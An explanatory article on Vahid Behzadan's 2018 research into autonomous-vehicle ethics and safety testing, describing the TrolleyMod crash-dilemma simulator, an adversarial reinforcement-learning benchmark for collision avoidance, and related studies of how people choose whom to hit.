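# Vahid Behzadan's work on ethics and safety testing for autonomous vehicles

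## Behzadan's two questions about autonomous vehicles

Vahid Behzadan is a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, in Connecticut, who works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. In 2018, while he was at Kansas State University, he co-wrote two papers about autonomous vehicles (AVs), which are driven by software. One paper is about whom an AV should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. For it, he and two colleagues built a driving simulation that puts a person in a car about to crash and records whom that person hits. The other is about how easily another driver can make an AV crash. For that paper, he and a colleague trained a simulated driver to run into an AV, to measure how well the AV's software avoids collisions.

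Behzadan worked in computer security before he worked on cars. GrantForward, a research-funding service, lists a 2016 work of his from the University of Nevada, Reno, on jamming covert radio networks. From 2017 on, it lists a series of papers he wrote with Arslan Munir of Kansas State about attacks on machine-learning systems. Behzadan earned his doctorate at Kansas State and co-founded its AI safety research initiative. He founded and directs the Secure and Assured Intelligent Learning (SAIL) research group at the University of New Haven, according to the university's *About Vahid* page. By August 2025 he was an associate professor there, according to the university's *In the Media* (2025). He has described the group's subject as the "science of making bad decisions", whether people or machines make them.

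Behzadan and Munir released the collision paper, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), in June 2018, and *IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Magazine* later published it. That November, Behzadan, James Minton and Munir released *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2018), which is named after its simulation. They presented it at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Honolulu in January 2019, and the proceedings include a five-page version (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2019).

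### Whom to hit

Philosophers call the choice between victims the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which someone can spare one person or group only by harming another. In Philippa Foot's original case, from 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it onto either of two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1985 article Behzadan and his co-authors cite, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. She compared this with a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. The problem is to find a principle that explains the difference, or to show that there isn't one.

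The version for cars is close to Foot's tram. For example, a car's brakes fail and it must hit bystanders on one side of the road or the other. A philosopher can leave the dilemma open, but if software is steering the car, someone's design determines which side it hits. Nobody expects a considered moral judgement from a human driver with one second to react, but the developers of an AV have months to decide, and their decision applies to every car that runs the software.

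Behzadan and colleagues observe that people expect an AV to make better decisions than a human driver in such a crash, because it can observe and compute more. But judging which decision is better requires ethical principles, which they think are difficult to specify formally, and perhaps impossible in practice. They add that these principles differ between cultures and places and change over time.

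They address this through value alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values of the people it serves or affects. Their version has two steps, measuring a society's norms and values and then building them into the machine. This turns an ethical problem into a data collection problem, and it rests on the large assumption that what people choose is a good guide to what the car ought to do. Researchers also disagree about whether trolley-style crashes are a sensible way to study people's values. Much of the research on AV ethics has focused on high-stakes dilemmas and neglected everyday traffic, according to a study that Shipman (2025) publicised for North Carolina State University.

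### Reward functions, written and inferred

Both papers rely on reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. An agent, here a simulated driver, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function, $R(s_t, a_t)$, computes this number from the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at time $t$. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole drive. Behzadan and Munir use deep RL, in which a neural network computes the policy.

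A reward function for driving can be quite short. Behzadan and Munir give this one for an AV that has to get round a race track quickly:

$$R_t = V_x\cos\theta - V_x\sin\theta - V_x|d| - \eta C$$

Here $V_x$ is the car's forward speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre of the track. The variable $\eta$ is 1 if the car has hit something and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the collision penalty. A car in the middle of the track, pointing straight along it at a speed of 20, gets a reward of 20 at that step. If it points 10 degrees off, the reward is about 16. If it hits something while going straight and $C$ is 5, the reward is still 15, so training may well produce a driver that crashes when doing so lets it go faster. If $C$ is 500, the reward for the same step is −480.

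So the size of $C$ is a value judgement, although it looks like a technical setting. The formula also has only one $C$, which makes the penalty for hitting a traffic cone the same as for hitting a child. That is tolerable on a race track, but a car on a city street that must choose between two groups of pedestrians needs different penalties for different collisions. The trolley question is in effect about what those penalties should be.

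Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to estimate them from what people do. Ordinary RL takes the reward function as given and searches for the policy that maximises expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, usually a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. IRL goes the other way. It takes behaviour as given and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour does at least as well as any alternative. If the method works, the recovered function is a numerical description of what the person cares about, and an engineer can use it to train an AV.

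IRL is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who swerves left into one adult to avoid two on the right may want fewer people to die, or may just tend to swerve left. A function that gives zero to every outcome fits too, because it makes all choices equally good. To rule out more of these functions, a researcher needs many choices under varied conditions and some assumption about how often people fail to do what they intend. This is one reason Behzadan and his co-authors treat data collection as a major hurdle. They built TrolleyMod to gather the choices, and put a demonstration with IRL at the top of their list of future work.

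The collision paper uses RL in the ordinary direction, from reward function to behavior. Behzadan and Munir write an unusual reward function that trains a driver to seek collisions.

### How easily another driver can cause a crash

Engineers have built collision avoidance software for AVs using control theory, hand-written rules and, more recently, machine learning. Behzadan and Munir worry that safety guarantees get harder to give as the methods and settings grow more complex, and that developers tend to check each new method using their own procedures and assumptions. A buyer or regulator would have trouble finding out which of two systems was safer.

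Behzadan and Munir take their main warning from aviation's Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and gives them instructions for avoiding a collision. TCAS met the US Federal Aviation Administration's rigorous requirements before airlines adopted it widely. But Behzadan and Munir cite later research that found it highly unreliable in dense modern airspace, where it can even help to bring about an inevitable collision state, in which every possible manoeuvre ends in a crash. The tests it had passed did not cover those conditions.

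TCAS fails in this example without anyone intending it to. The other precedent Behzadan and Munir mention is a 2015 study showing that someone can deliberately alter a drone's flight path by threatening to collide with it. If a system reliably moves out of the way, other people can use that behavior to control where it goes. While a safety engineer might ask how often a car crashes in normal traffic, Behzadan draws on his security background, and he and Munir ask what happens when another driver has studied the car and is trying to make it crash. They treat the answer as a worst-case measure of the car's reliability.

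### Why the experiments run in simulation

Neither experiment could take place on a road. Researchers may not ask a volunteer to run over one pedestrian or another, and real dilemmas are too rare and uncontrolled to supply the large, representative samples that machine learning needs. An RL agent learns to cause crashes by trial and error, so it has to crash many times. In a simulator the crashes are harmless, and a researcher can put every subject, or every AV, through the same scene.

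Rare situations are a problem for AV testing in general. In Connecticut Public's *Self-Driving Cars Need To Learn How Humans Drive* (2018), Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University said that self-driving cars were fine in normal conditions on normal roads but did not really know how to deal with situations they had not seen. Engineers call a rare situation in which a driving system is likely to fail a corner case. A car can drive a very long way without encountering a particular corner case, but a simulator can produce it on demand. Testers still have to know which situations to produce. Behzadan and Munir think that randomly placed obstacles and prepared test scenes are likely to miss the critical ones, so they train an opponent to find them.

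Results from a simulated crash apply to a real car only as far as the simulator resembles the road. Behzadan and Munir write that the simulator has to account for the physics of the vehicle, the terrain, the state of the road, other objects and the kind of traffic. The more recent *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents two tests for AVs, a "Driver Licensing Test" and a "Driving Intelligence Test", and reports simulations as well as field trials at the Mcity Test Facility in Michigan.

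### What Behzadan thinks of AVs

In an interview with Unite.AI, a website about artificial intelligence, Behzadan said he was "deeply concerned" about even semi-autonomous vehicles, in which software does part of the driving and a human must stay ready to take over. He saw a serious lack of safety standards and agreed testing procedures. But in his view, AVs achieve their aim if they make errors less often than human drivers and those errors do less harm.

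This is a lower standard than the one in his collision paper. Few human drivers on an ordinary road are trying to hit anyone, so an AV could have a much better record than people, and an opponent trained to cause a collision could still defeat it quickly. Behzadan and Munir also compare two pieces of software with each other in the collision paper, with no human drivers involved. The TrolleyMod paper is closer to the standard he set in the interview. According to that paper, most earlier simulations cannot measure human performance in real time, so researchers have no baseline for judging the AI.

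His complaint about standards still applies. In February 2026 Katie Driggs-Campbell, an engineer at the University of Illinois, said that there was still no agreed standard or test for how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers (Grainger College of Engineering, 2026). There is now much more evidence comparing the two than in 2018, and it favours the cars. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found that the driverless cars of the robotaxi company Waymo were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, adds that the study also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. The crash figure is relevant to Behzadan's first condition, that errors be rarer. His second, that they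 do less harm, cannot be judged from a count of crashes alone, and Waymo's record is no guide to the semi-autonomous cars that worried him.

A good average can also hide a serious weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after some of them drove into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. An unusual road layout was enough to cause the failure, without any attack on the cars. *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that the department called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

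Behzadan does not seem to have commented publicly on any of this. Apart from the Unite.AI interview, he appears to have made no public statement about AVs since the two papers, and GrantForward's list of his publications, which runs to 2024, has no paper on them after 2019. His later work covers topics such as deception between AI agents, brain-computer interfaces and attacks on language models. He has remained interested in regulation, and in 2023 he joined a Connecticut working group on AI policy. In the University of New Haven's *Professor's Artificial Intelligence Expertise Helps to Inform Connecticut State Policy* (December 2023), he recommended "informed regulation" of AI that promotes transparency and accountability and has a solid technical basis. He was speaking about AI in general and did not mention cars.

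## How TrolleyMod stages and records a forced crash

In TrolleyMod, the simulated car accelerates on its own towards people on both sides of a road, and the human driver can steer but cannot brake. Behzadan and colleagues built it because they saw three faults in existing platforms. Most could not measure human drivers in real time for comparison with an AI. Most also greatly simplified the dilemma and might omit details that matter to an ethical decision. Most of the recent ones ran on software that was closed or very hard to adapt.

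The best known of these platforms is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asks visitors to judge what an AV should do in a few simple trolley problems. Behzadan and colleagues find its results interesting but doubt that anyone could derive a practical policy for a real car from them, because the scenes are crude and the experiment neglects outside influences that vary with time and culture. They also object that it ignores environmental nudges, features of a setting that push people towards one choice while leaving the others open. MIT had released the data but not the simulation's code, so other researchers could not modify the experiment.

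The objection about culture is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which cites the Moral Machine's results as evidence that ethical principles differ between cultures. The objection about code is easier to accept, and other projects had similar problems. Ethical Autonomous Vehicles, a smaller project, had few scenarios and little documentation, and nobody seemed to be maintaining it. In 2016, Frison, Wintersberger and Riener put people in a moving, high-fidelity driving simulator, which is similar to what TrolleyMod aims for, but Behzadan and colleagues found too little published detail to replicate the set-up.

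### Building a scene

TrolleyMod is a modification of CARLA (short for Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator of city driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presented the simulator as a way to train and test AV software without the cost and danger of real streets. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, a game engine that draws the scene and calculates how objects move and collide. A server runs the simulated town, and a separate Python program, the client, sends it commands to steer, accelerate or brake the car and receives sensor readings in return. The client can also reset the simulation, change the weather or alter the number of cars and pedestrians.

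In 2017 CARLA's sensors were cameras and two "pseudo-sensors", which gave the exact distance to whatever was in view and a label for it, such as road, pole or pedestrian. The client could also read the car's position, speed and acceleration, the accumulated impact of its collisions, and the exact position of every moving object.

With this arrangement, either a person or a program can drive. Behzadan and colleagues give the example of a deep RL agent, which a researcher could connect through Python. The agent could face the same scenes as the human subjects.

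An experimenter staging a trolley problem needs particular people in a particular place, and a record of who they were. CARLA's own pedestrians are unsuitable because they wander around town in randomly chosen outfits and try to avoid cars. If a car hits one, CARLA deletes it and soon creates another somewhere else. TrolleyMod therefore attaches extra information to pedestrians, vehicles and props such as traffic cones. CARLA already had classes for pedestrians (*Walker*) and vehicles (*CarlaWheeledVehicle*), and Behzadan's team wrote one for props (*StaticActor*).

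Every object has two fields. *TestNum* is a whole number that keeps track of the current scenario, and *GroupMemberNames* is a string with the names and properties of all the victims in that scenario. A pedestrian also has an age, a gender, the ID number and size of their group, and any special traits, such as pregnancy or disability.

The experimenter lists the objects and their details in a text file, with one entry per object. TrolleyMod matches each entry to a type of object in Unreal Engine. The experimenter then runs a tool called *ScenarioGen* in the Unreal editor to generate a scenario before the simulation starts. The experimenter can then add more scenarios by hand in unused parts of the map. Each added scenario needs a *Target* object for the recording script to recognise the scenario.

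### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether drivers will hit one older person to spare three younger adults. An older woman stands on the left side of the road and the three adults stand on the right. The pedestrians' fields could hold these values:

| Pedestrian | Age | Gender | Group ID | Group size | Special traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 74 | Female | 1 | 1 | None |
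| Right | 29 | Male | 2 | 3 | None |
| Right | 34 | Female | 2 | 3 | None |
| Right | 41 | Male | 2 | 3 | None |

All four have a *TestNum* of 1, and each has a *GroupMemberNames* string that lists all of them.

When the simulation starts, the event *BeginPlay* calls the function *InitValues*, which sets up the environment and the objects' attributes. *BeginPlay* then links the subject's car to a hit event, so that any collision triggers the functions that handle it. Unreal Engine then calls a node, *Event Tick*, at every frame, which makes the car accelerate. The subject has to decide quickly and can only swerve left or right. The experimenter can also add invisible barriers to block any gap the car might escape through.

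If the subject swerves left and hits the woman, the hit event fires. Because she is an intended victim, the function *SetDisplay* produces a message describing what the car hit. *CollisionHandler* then copies her data into a variable, *Output*, and prepares the next scenario. TrolleyMod writes the results to a text file or sends them over a network connection only after the subject has been through every scenario in a list, *Locations*. On this description, a subject who found the task upsetting and quit halfway would leave no results.

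If the subject gets past all four pedestrians and hits something else, TrolleyMod turns the car back in the right direction, links it to the hit event again and lets the subject carry on. The subject therefore cannot end the scenario without hitting a pedestrian, unless the experimenter has made a wall one of the targets and the subject steers into it. The paper does not mention any record of these resets, so someone who tried twice to miss everybody before hitting the woman would apparently leave the same entry as someone who aimed at her from the start.

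The scenario also ends at the first contact with a victim. If the subject swerves right and the car hits one of the three adults, TrolleyMod doesn't calculate whether it would have hit the other two or whether anyone would have survived. The experimenter assumes that hitting the group kills all three. This is a reasonable design, since philosophers also decide the outcomes of trolley problems in advance. But it means CARLA's realistic physics affects what the subject experiences much more than what the researcher can analyse.

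### TrolleyMod against its own three complaints

TrolleyMod only partly solves the problem of measuring human drivers in real time. Its subjects do act in real time, and a researcher could compare whom they hit with whom an AI hits in the same scenes. Behzadan and colleagues write that the program records "the subject's actions", but in their account of a run, the output data come from the object the car hit. In the example, the output would contain the older woman's details. If *GroupMemberNames* works as they describe, the output would also list the three people the subject spared, which is useful because IRL requires data on the alternatives as well as the choice. The description doesn't mention when the subject began to steer, how sharply they steered or how fast the car was going. So the log has no reaction times, and a researcher could not use it to distinguish a decision from a last-moment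 flinch. CARLA already supplied the car's speed, position and collision impact, so a programmer could have added some of these measurements easily.

*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* reports how 31 undergraduates responded to several programmed crashes in a different driving simulator. They made a higher percentage of utilitarian choices, meaning those that do the least harm overall, when they had more time to take in their surroundings. They also tended to steer right rather than left. In the invented scenario, a habit of steering right would look like a willingness to kill three adults to save one older woman. An experimenter can guard against this by adding a second scenario with the two groups swapped. To find out whether people chose differently when they had longer to look, the experimenter would also need a record of the timing.

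The log also seems to record nothing about the person driving, not even an ID number. An experimenter could hand out a questionnaire and match the answers to the output files, but TrolleyMod does not help with that. This gap is surprising because the paper starts from the idea that values differ between cultures and criticizes the Moral Machine for neglecting culture.

TrolleyMod has a three-dimensional street and a moving car. An experimenter can change the setting and the weather, and so could study the nudges that the Moral Machine left out. But the car is not much like a real one, because it accelerates by itself, has no working brake and runs into invisible walls. *Simulation Framework for Driving Data Collection and Object Detection Algorithms* (Govada, 2020), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, criticises TrolleyMod as not very immersive or realistic because participants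 start the test without enough time to understand the environment or the interface. If that is right, some of their first choices may be mistakes.

The complaint about closed code is the one TrolleyMod addresses best. Behzadan's team released the software with online documentation, and anyone could change the victims, the map or the program itself. Users had to design their own experiments and would still need to learn the Unreal editor. Someone would also have to keep the code working as the software it depends on changes.

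### What became of TrolleyMod

Behzadan and colleagues presented a tool and reported no data from human subjects, leaving the experiments for later. Besides the demonstration with IRL, they planned to support more of the well-known moral dilemmas and to run more experiments by spreading the work over several computers. They also wanted web and smartphone versions, which could have reached far more people than a desktop simulator. But someone using a phone is in much the same position as a visitor to the Moral Machine, so TrolleyMod would probably have lost some of the realism that was a reason for building it.

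Development seems to have stopped almost immediately. According to Govada, TrolleyMod was last updated in December 2018, a month after the paper came out, and relied on versions of CARLA and Unreal Engine that were no longer supported. In June 2026, the *TrolleyMod* entry on awesome.facts.dev, a software index, was still labelled "IN PROGRESS", although the code had not changed in more than seven years. Seven users had starred the project and three had copied it. CARLA has almost 13,000 stars according to Ecosyste.ms, another software index, and the name of its default code branch, "ue5-dev", suggests that it uses Unreal Engine 5. Anyone who wanted to use TrolleyMod today would have to rewrite parts of it or run old software.

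Govada wanted to know more than whom a driver hits, and built a new framework on a later version of CARLA. It has a steering wheel and pedals, so the subject can brake. Three of its four scenarios are unavoidable crashes based on trolley problems, placed around corners so that the subject comes upon them suddenly during a drive. In the fourth, the subject drives through a school zone and has to weigh arriving sooner against driving safely. Real drivers face this choice every day, and researchers can learn from it without simulating a fatal crash.

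Govada's framework also records much more, logging data from cameras, a laser scanner, motion sensors and satellite positioning, along with collisions and lane departures. Govada plotted the car's path from one test run on the map, marked each collision and retrieved the camera image and laser scan from that moment. A researcher could use a record like this to see whether a driver slowed down or changed course before hitting someone.

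Govada also planned to have each participant answer a 57-item survey of personal values. Researchers would use the answers and the driving data to design AV controllers that imitate different kinds of driver. The thesis focuses on "benevolent" drivers, who would sacrifice themselves for pedestrians, and "power" drivers, who would run over pedestrians to save themselves. TrolleyMod could not distinguish the two unless an experimenter added a target that represented self-sacrifice. Govada, too, reported only sample runs and left the study with participants to future work.

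Two years later, the Arizona State researchers still had no such study to report. *CHARTOPOLIS* (Ulhas, Ravichander and colleagues, 2022) describes a model town where people drive small robot cars by remote control, and a copy of that town in CARLA. The researchers planned to have the same people drive in both, to find out whether people behave differently when a crash has physical consequences. They would record steering, pedal angle and braking, and give participants questionnaires on personality, values, moral priorities and driving style. They were less interested in single dilemmas than Behzadan's team had been. In their view, drivers take ethical stances all the time, and an aggressive driver can seem less ethical than a defensive one without having to choose between victims.

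Researchers now use CARLA to record people driving. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 licensed drivers used a wheel and pedals while the system logged their control inputs. They drove the same 55 routes under three instructions about driving style. *PersonaDrive* aimed to make simulated drivers behave more like people in everyday traffic, where someone might drive cautiously on an unfamiliar road and aggressively when in a hurry.

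## What forced crashes can show about people's values

Behzadan and colleagues want engineers to be able to use TrolleyMod's results to train AVs on "social values that are inferred from observations". An engineer who did this would assume that a swerve is a choice, that the choice expresses something the driver values, and that a car ought to act on that value. The TrolleyMod team had no data from drivers, so the evidence on these assumptions comes from other people's experiments.

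### Turning swerves into a preference

Suppose that 100 drivers meet one person on the left of the road and three on the right, and that 70 of them steer left and spare the three. (The counts are invented.) A logit model, a standard way of turning choices into a measure of preference, assumes that

$$P(\text{spare the three}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

where $v$ is the extra value drivers put on the group compared with the single person. If $v$ is 0, drivers spare the group half the time, and as $v$ grows they spare it more reliably. A share of 70% gives $v = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

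But some of the 70 may have steered left out of habit. If $b$ is the strength of that habit, the experimenter has measured only $v + b = 0.85$ and can't tell how much of it is $v$. The experimenter can separate the two by swapping the groups. Suppose another 100 drivers meet the three people on the left, and 60 of them still steer left and hit the group. Then $b - v = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, which makes $b$ about 0.63 and $v$ only 0.22. Without the habit, about 55 drivers in 100 would spare the three. Choosing the sides at random for each driver gives much the same protection, because drivers steering out of habit then hit the group as often as the single person.

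Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, fitted models of this kind to real choices. Their 105 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and used arrow keys to choose between two lanes, usually with an object, an animal or a person in each. One model gave each obstacle its own value and included terms for preferring one side and for staying in the starting lane. The fitted value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, which implies that people choosing between them would spare the boy about 65% of the time. When participants had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 92% of their choices. But many of those choices were easy, such as a person against an object, and a simpler model that gave all individual humans the same value predicted about as accurately. The experiment is good evidence that people value humans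 above animals and objects, but weak evidence about which humans they value most.

When one lane was empty, participants hit the obstacle in the other lane, almost certainly by mistake, in 2.8% of trials with four seconds to choose and 12% with one second. Someone choosing a lane at random would hit the obstacle half the time, so as many as a quarter of the one-second choices may have been guesses. An experimenter could add a similar check to TrolleyMod by putting a traffic cone on one side of the road and a person on the other.

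### Choices on a website

The largest collection of trolley-style choices comes from a website, the Moral Machine, and involves no driving. Visitors see two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, one in which the AV stays on course and one in which it swerves, and click on the one they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. By averaging over the other factors, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

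Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When one side was young and the other old, they spared the young about three times in four, a difference in probability of 0.49. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

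Visitors to the Moral Machine also had to favour somebody. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans and Britons similar questions, but gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of the people without that option, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those who had it chose equal treatment. In a published reply, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The team also had data from more than 585,000 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and who could leave a slider in the middle. These visitors still favoured the young, but no longer favoured people of high social status. Each slider's starting position was based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting.

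Drivers in TrolleyMod can't choose equal treatment either. A driver who thinks that age should not count still has to hit the older person or the younger one. If many drivers held that belief, their choices would split evenly. An experimenter would see the same split if everyone swerved at random, or if half the drivers strongly favoured the young and half the old.

### Choices in a virtual car

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, by Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), came closer to what Behzadan's team had in mind. They analysed the choices of 189 people with an average age of 24, who wore headsets and chose between two lanes as a virtual car moved at a steady 36 km/h. Fog hid the pedestrians so that everyone had four seconds to decide. In the trials on group size, the experimenters randomised the sides, and all the pedestrians were adult men.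 When one man stood in one lane and two in the other, 7 of the 189 participants hit the larger group. Twelve did so when it had four men, and seven when it had six.

A split of 182 to 7 gives a $v$ of about 3.3, far above the 0.85 in the invented example. The seven are 3.7% of participants, close to the error rate Sütfeld and colleagues found when participants also had four seconds, so some may have pressed the wrong key. The preference didn't get stronger as the group grew. Participants may have followed a simple rule of hitting fewer people, or the preference may already have been too strong with a group of two for the experiment to detect an increase. Either way, a researcher using IRL would learn from these choices that people prefer fewer deaths, but not how much each additional death matters to them.

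Participants also spared children over adults, even when the adults were kneeling and so no taller than the children. They were willing to drive on a sidewalk to save a larger group, and many drove off a cliff to save others. A threshold between four and five pedestrians best fit the self-sacrifice results.

At least one participant stayed on the road for a different reason. He thought the car was too slow to kill anyone in the group, but that going over the cliff would kill him. His choice looks selfish if the researcher assumes every collision is fatal, but fairly sensible if he was right about the speed. TrolleyMod has the same weakness because it records whom a driver hit but not what the driver expected to happen to them. Faulhaber and colleagues also lost 15 participants who felt sick or disagreed with the set-up, so their data may leave out some of the people who most objected to choosing.

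### A crash without warning

Faulhaber's participants had seen the kinds of pedestrian beforehand and knew they would have to choose. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?*, surprised 16 licensed drivers. Each drove a full-sized simulator for 10 to 12 uneventful minutes. Then a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and came straight at them, and their brakes stopped working. They could steer left into the bus, steer right into barrels or barriers, or hit the truck head-on. Nine steered left, three steered right and four did not steer.

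Afterwards the drivers watched a video of the scene and picked the response they considered most ethical. Eleven picked one that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it at the wheel. Half of the drivers had done what they later recommended. Of the other eight, six had hit the bus and then picked an option that spared it, and two had done the reverse. If drivers were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time. The study is too small to show that drivers in general act differently from how they say they should.

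If the gap is real, it is a good reason to use simulators, because a survey would give the wrong idea of what drivers do. But it also casts doubt on whether a swerve expresses the driver's values. None of the 16 drivers described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues are not sure the drivers noticed the school bus. If they didn't, they can't have been weighing the lives of the people in it. The bus was also always on the left, so a habit of steering left would produce the same result. The researchers may have measured the drivers' reflexes accurately in the simulator but learned more about the drivers' values from the interview.

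Other evidence suggests the simulator itself makes little difference. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two experiments in which people made much the same choices whether they read about traffic dilemmas or saw them in virtual reality. Surprise may explain why Pradhan's drivers seemed less consistent. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, including one on 32 drivers who had two seconds to react and could not see well. Those drivers did not choose the option that harmed the fewest people, and they glanced to the sides less often at the critical moment.

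However, lack of time can't explain every gap between words and actions. In another experiment in that review, which gave both groups ten seconds, 70% of people pushed a man off a virtual footbridge to save five others, while only 20% of those who read about the same case called pushing him acceptable. Those figures alone don't show whether the push or the disapproval better reflected people's values.

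A TrolleyMod subject faces one crash after another, so only the first can come as a surprise. Pradhan and colleagues gave each driver a single crash for this reason. A researcher using TrolleyMod would have to decide whether to study a driver's first reaction or the more deliberate later choices, and should probably analyse them separately.

### Whether cars need an answer

Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević think forced crashes are the wrong thing to study and argue that everyday decisions matter more, according to NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023). For example, a driver may have to choose between hitting a car and swerving into traffic because they sped and ran a red light. The three designed seven ordinary scenarios in virtual reality, such as a parent trying to get a child to school on time. They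 varied the parent's character, whether the parent obeyed the traffic signal, and what happened as a result. Participants would rate how moral the driver's behaviour was, but when NC State announced the work, the team had run only pilot tests.

The Moral Machine team has a reply to the charge that its dilemmas are unrealistic. One of the researchers said in an Inside Science article that over millions or billions of encounters, either more cyclists or more passengers will die, depending on how cars behave. The team calls this the "statistical trolley problem". It is a good reason to think that cars face moral trade-offs, but a weaker reason to stage forced crashes, because the trade-off consists of small risks in ordinary traffic. A researcher studying these risks would want to know how much room people leave a cyclist. Behzadan and colleagues say that others could adapt TrolleyMod to questions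 such as whether drivers obey traffic laws, but this would require adding a brake so that drivers could stop at red lights.

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University who worked on the question with Ford, thinks that traffic law already settles most of these dilemmas. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that an AV owes every road user a duty of care and may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist swerves into its lane, the car may cross the centre line when the other side is clear, but it must not swerve into an oncoming car, whose occupants had nothing to do with the problem. Gerdes thinks the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else, and he rejects counting the likely casualties on each side.

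Hölzer, a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology who also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. In *Enter Technico* (2025), he argues that a car in a crash scenario should brake by default, because nobody can reliably predict what will happen if it swerves. He cites a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Swerving into either group of pedestrians in TrolleyMod would break the condition on collisions. He adds that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and can't always tell how many people are in front of them.

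TrolleyMod's simulation has no brakes, so it cannot record the response that Hölzer recommends and that drivers tried first. Fourteen of Pradhan's 16 drivers pressed the brake pedal, and seven later included braking in what they considered the most ethical response. Behzadan's team could answer that brakes sometimes fail, as in their paper's example. Hölzer's default doesn't help in that case, and Gerdes's rule is less clear too, because none of the pedestrians caused the conflict. The objections make such cases look rarer and less important, but a car's software will still do something when one happens.

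Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair think the public has to decide how self-driving cars should act in forced crashes. They think neither ethical theory nor majority opinion is enough by itself. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which Hölzer discusses, they defend trolley cases as a way to isolate a moral question from the complications of a real accident. Hölzer raises an objection an engineer could make, that those complications are what make the decision hard.

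Leaving the decision to experts would not produce a clear answer either. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate AVs, or work in related fields. They asked about a car that must hit one of two pedestrians, and about another that must either hit a boulder and kill its occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian. Seventeen of the experts appealed to the number of lives, ten to the rules of the road and ten to who was responsible for the risk. Sixteen changed their minds about at least one case when the interviewers altered the details. Some wanted to steer towards one person rather than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. If we recorded only whom they chose to hit, this choice would look like a belief about the value of lives, although it was partly a judgement about engineering.

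### From what people do to what cars should do

Behzadan and colleagues anticipate objections about crude scenes, cultural differences and nudges, but do not discuss reflexes, a preference for equal treatment, traffic law or braking. They also do not explain why an AV should act on a society's values once someone has measured them.

Faulhaber and colleagues warn that copying human behaviour may commit the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as treating what people do as proof of what is right. The problem is worse if people expect AVs to decide better than human drivers, because a car that learned from drivers' swerves would also learn their mistakes. Sütfeld and colleagues think a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same context. But they also found that time pressure made those decisions less consistent, which they take as an argument for letting software decide.

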